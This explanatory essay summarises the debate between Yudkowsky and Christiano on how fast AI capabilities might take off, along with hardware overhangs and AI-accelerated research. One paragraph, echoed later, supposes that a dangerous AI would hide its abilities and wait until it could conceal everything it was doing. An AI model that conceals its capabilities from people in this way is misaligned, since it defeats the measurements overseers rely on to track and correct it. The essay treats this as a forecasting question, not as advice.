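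In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (February 2026), Byrnes withdrew his earlier claim that language models would plateau. He still expected them to struggle with problems unlike any that people had already solved.

Some recent evidence suggests that a new idea can change the pace of AI without a new kind of hardware. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability. It attributes this to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. This acceleration is an increase in the rate of progress, though, rather than a sudden jump in capability.

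### The dispute over continuity

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has been the main opponent of Yudkowsky's view since 2018. He predicts that the world economy will double in some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be a dramatic change, because it requires growth of about 19% a year. World output now grows less than 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

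Christiano argues that people can usually build a slightly worse version of something slightly earlier, and that a slightly worse version of a transformative AI would also have enormous effects. Yudkowsky replies that a system with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). An hour before the first nuclear pile became critical, it was almost critical and did almost nothing. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that simply flew 80% slower. AlphaGo, the first program to beat top Go players, added only a few innovations to earlier techniques and still broke the trend in playing strength.

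His most important example is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two separated recently in evolutionary terms and have similarly built brains, but only humans have been to the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution was selecting chimpanzees for survival, not for science or technology, so large gains in those abilities were still available. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years before opening a sales department. AI developers are always trying to make their systems useful, so they should make such gains as they go.

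Yudkowsky accepts that the path may differ, but thinks the chimpanzee example still shows that a small change to a brain can make it far more general. Human brains evolved for making hand axes, yet humans can build nuclear plants. This is a fair reason to think such changes exist, but weaker evidence that AI developers will come across one after a long period of steady progress. Alexander, who started out sympathetic to both men, ended up thinking that the example should not be given much weight.

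Yudkowsky's better argument is that steady progress in ability can have sudden effects. Alexander illustrates it with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results only in a paper in a minor journal, but going from 66 to 200 transforms society. Yudkowsky adds that regulation may keep useful AI out of the economy until very late. He also argues that a dangerous AI would have reason to hide, and would wait to act until it could conceal everything it was doing, not just 95% of it. Code-breaking is similar, since the number of qubits may grow smoothly while the number of broken keys stays at zero.

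Christiano responds by asking for a measure. If the score on a language test is the wrong thing to track, he is willing to predict gradual change in money earned, jobs done or anything else that people can count. This is a strong reply to vague claims of a jump, but a weaker one to the scenario in which AI hides its abilities, because by assumption no measure would reveal them. That scenario needs separate evidence that AI systems would deceive people for long enough.

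Christiano also explains AlphaGo by how few people had invested in its field, and expects fewer such surprises as investment grows. AI Impacts relies on the rarity of jumps in technology generally, but one commenter in *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* went through a list of technologies and found a plausible large jump in many more than the 5% others had assumed. Both claims could be true, because if a quarter of technologies jumped at some point in a century of development, the chance of a jump in any particular decade would be only about 2.5%. A jump in AI matters most if it comes close to the point where AI can do what people do, so the 2.5% figure is more relevant, unless something about that point makes a jump more likely.

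AI Impacts is also unimpressed by the argument that developers could copy the first human-level AI across all the world's computers. It says the same is true of any software, including a new audio player, which does not cause a jump because it replaces one that is only slightly worse. Copying could enlarge a jump but not create one. The group grants that human-level software written at the time would have spread very quickly, since the world's computers were running nothing nearly as good. Today a new system would replace AI that is already very capable, so the possible jump is smaller.

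Neither side is certain. Christiano gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Forecasters on Metaculus gave his prediction about the economy a 69% chance of coming true after the debate, about four points lower than before. The two men also found one small thing to bet on, whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, within a few years. Yudkowsky thought this somewhat more likely than Christiano did. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, which slightly favours Yudkowsky, but rapid steady progress would have led to the same result. As Alexander notes, both men expect steady growth for now and disagree mainly about how it ends.

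### Whether AI shortens the wait

AI can speed up research on both hardware and ideas, but probably not equally. Yudkowsky once asked how long minds that ran a million times as fast as ours would take to produce the next generation of computer chips, which took people about 18 months. Such minds would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Suppose that 12 of the 18 months were spent thinking and six were spent building and testing. Speeding up only the thinking would cut the total to six months, a threefold gain. If an idea had instead taken 17 months of thinking and one month of experiments, the same minds would have it in a month, 18 times as fast.

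For Shor's algorithm, this suggests that AI will help most by reducing the size of the quantum computer needed, for instance by finding better error-correcting codes, though engineers would still have to build the machine. AI could also find ways to break some cryptographic codes on ordinary computers, as it may have done in 2026, which would make a quantum computer unnecessary for those codes.

In AI, faster research can either shrink a hardware overhang or enlarge it. If AI finds a missing idea in 2028 that people would have found in 2038, the jump will be smaller, because it will happen before another ten years' worth of chips have been added. It will also come sooner, leaving people less time to prepare. If AI improves chip design faster than it finds ideas for using the chips, the overhang will grow.

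Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says that the way AI methods depend on scale could support an argument either for or against a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. If the best new methods work well only on larger machines, an AI researcher with a fixed number of chips may soon run out of useful improvements. But if human researchers have neglected methods that suit a fixed number of chips, as they may have, AI would have plenty left to find. Forethought also takes this dependence as moderate evidence that governments could not hold back progress in algorithms without limiting computing power too.
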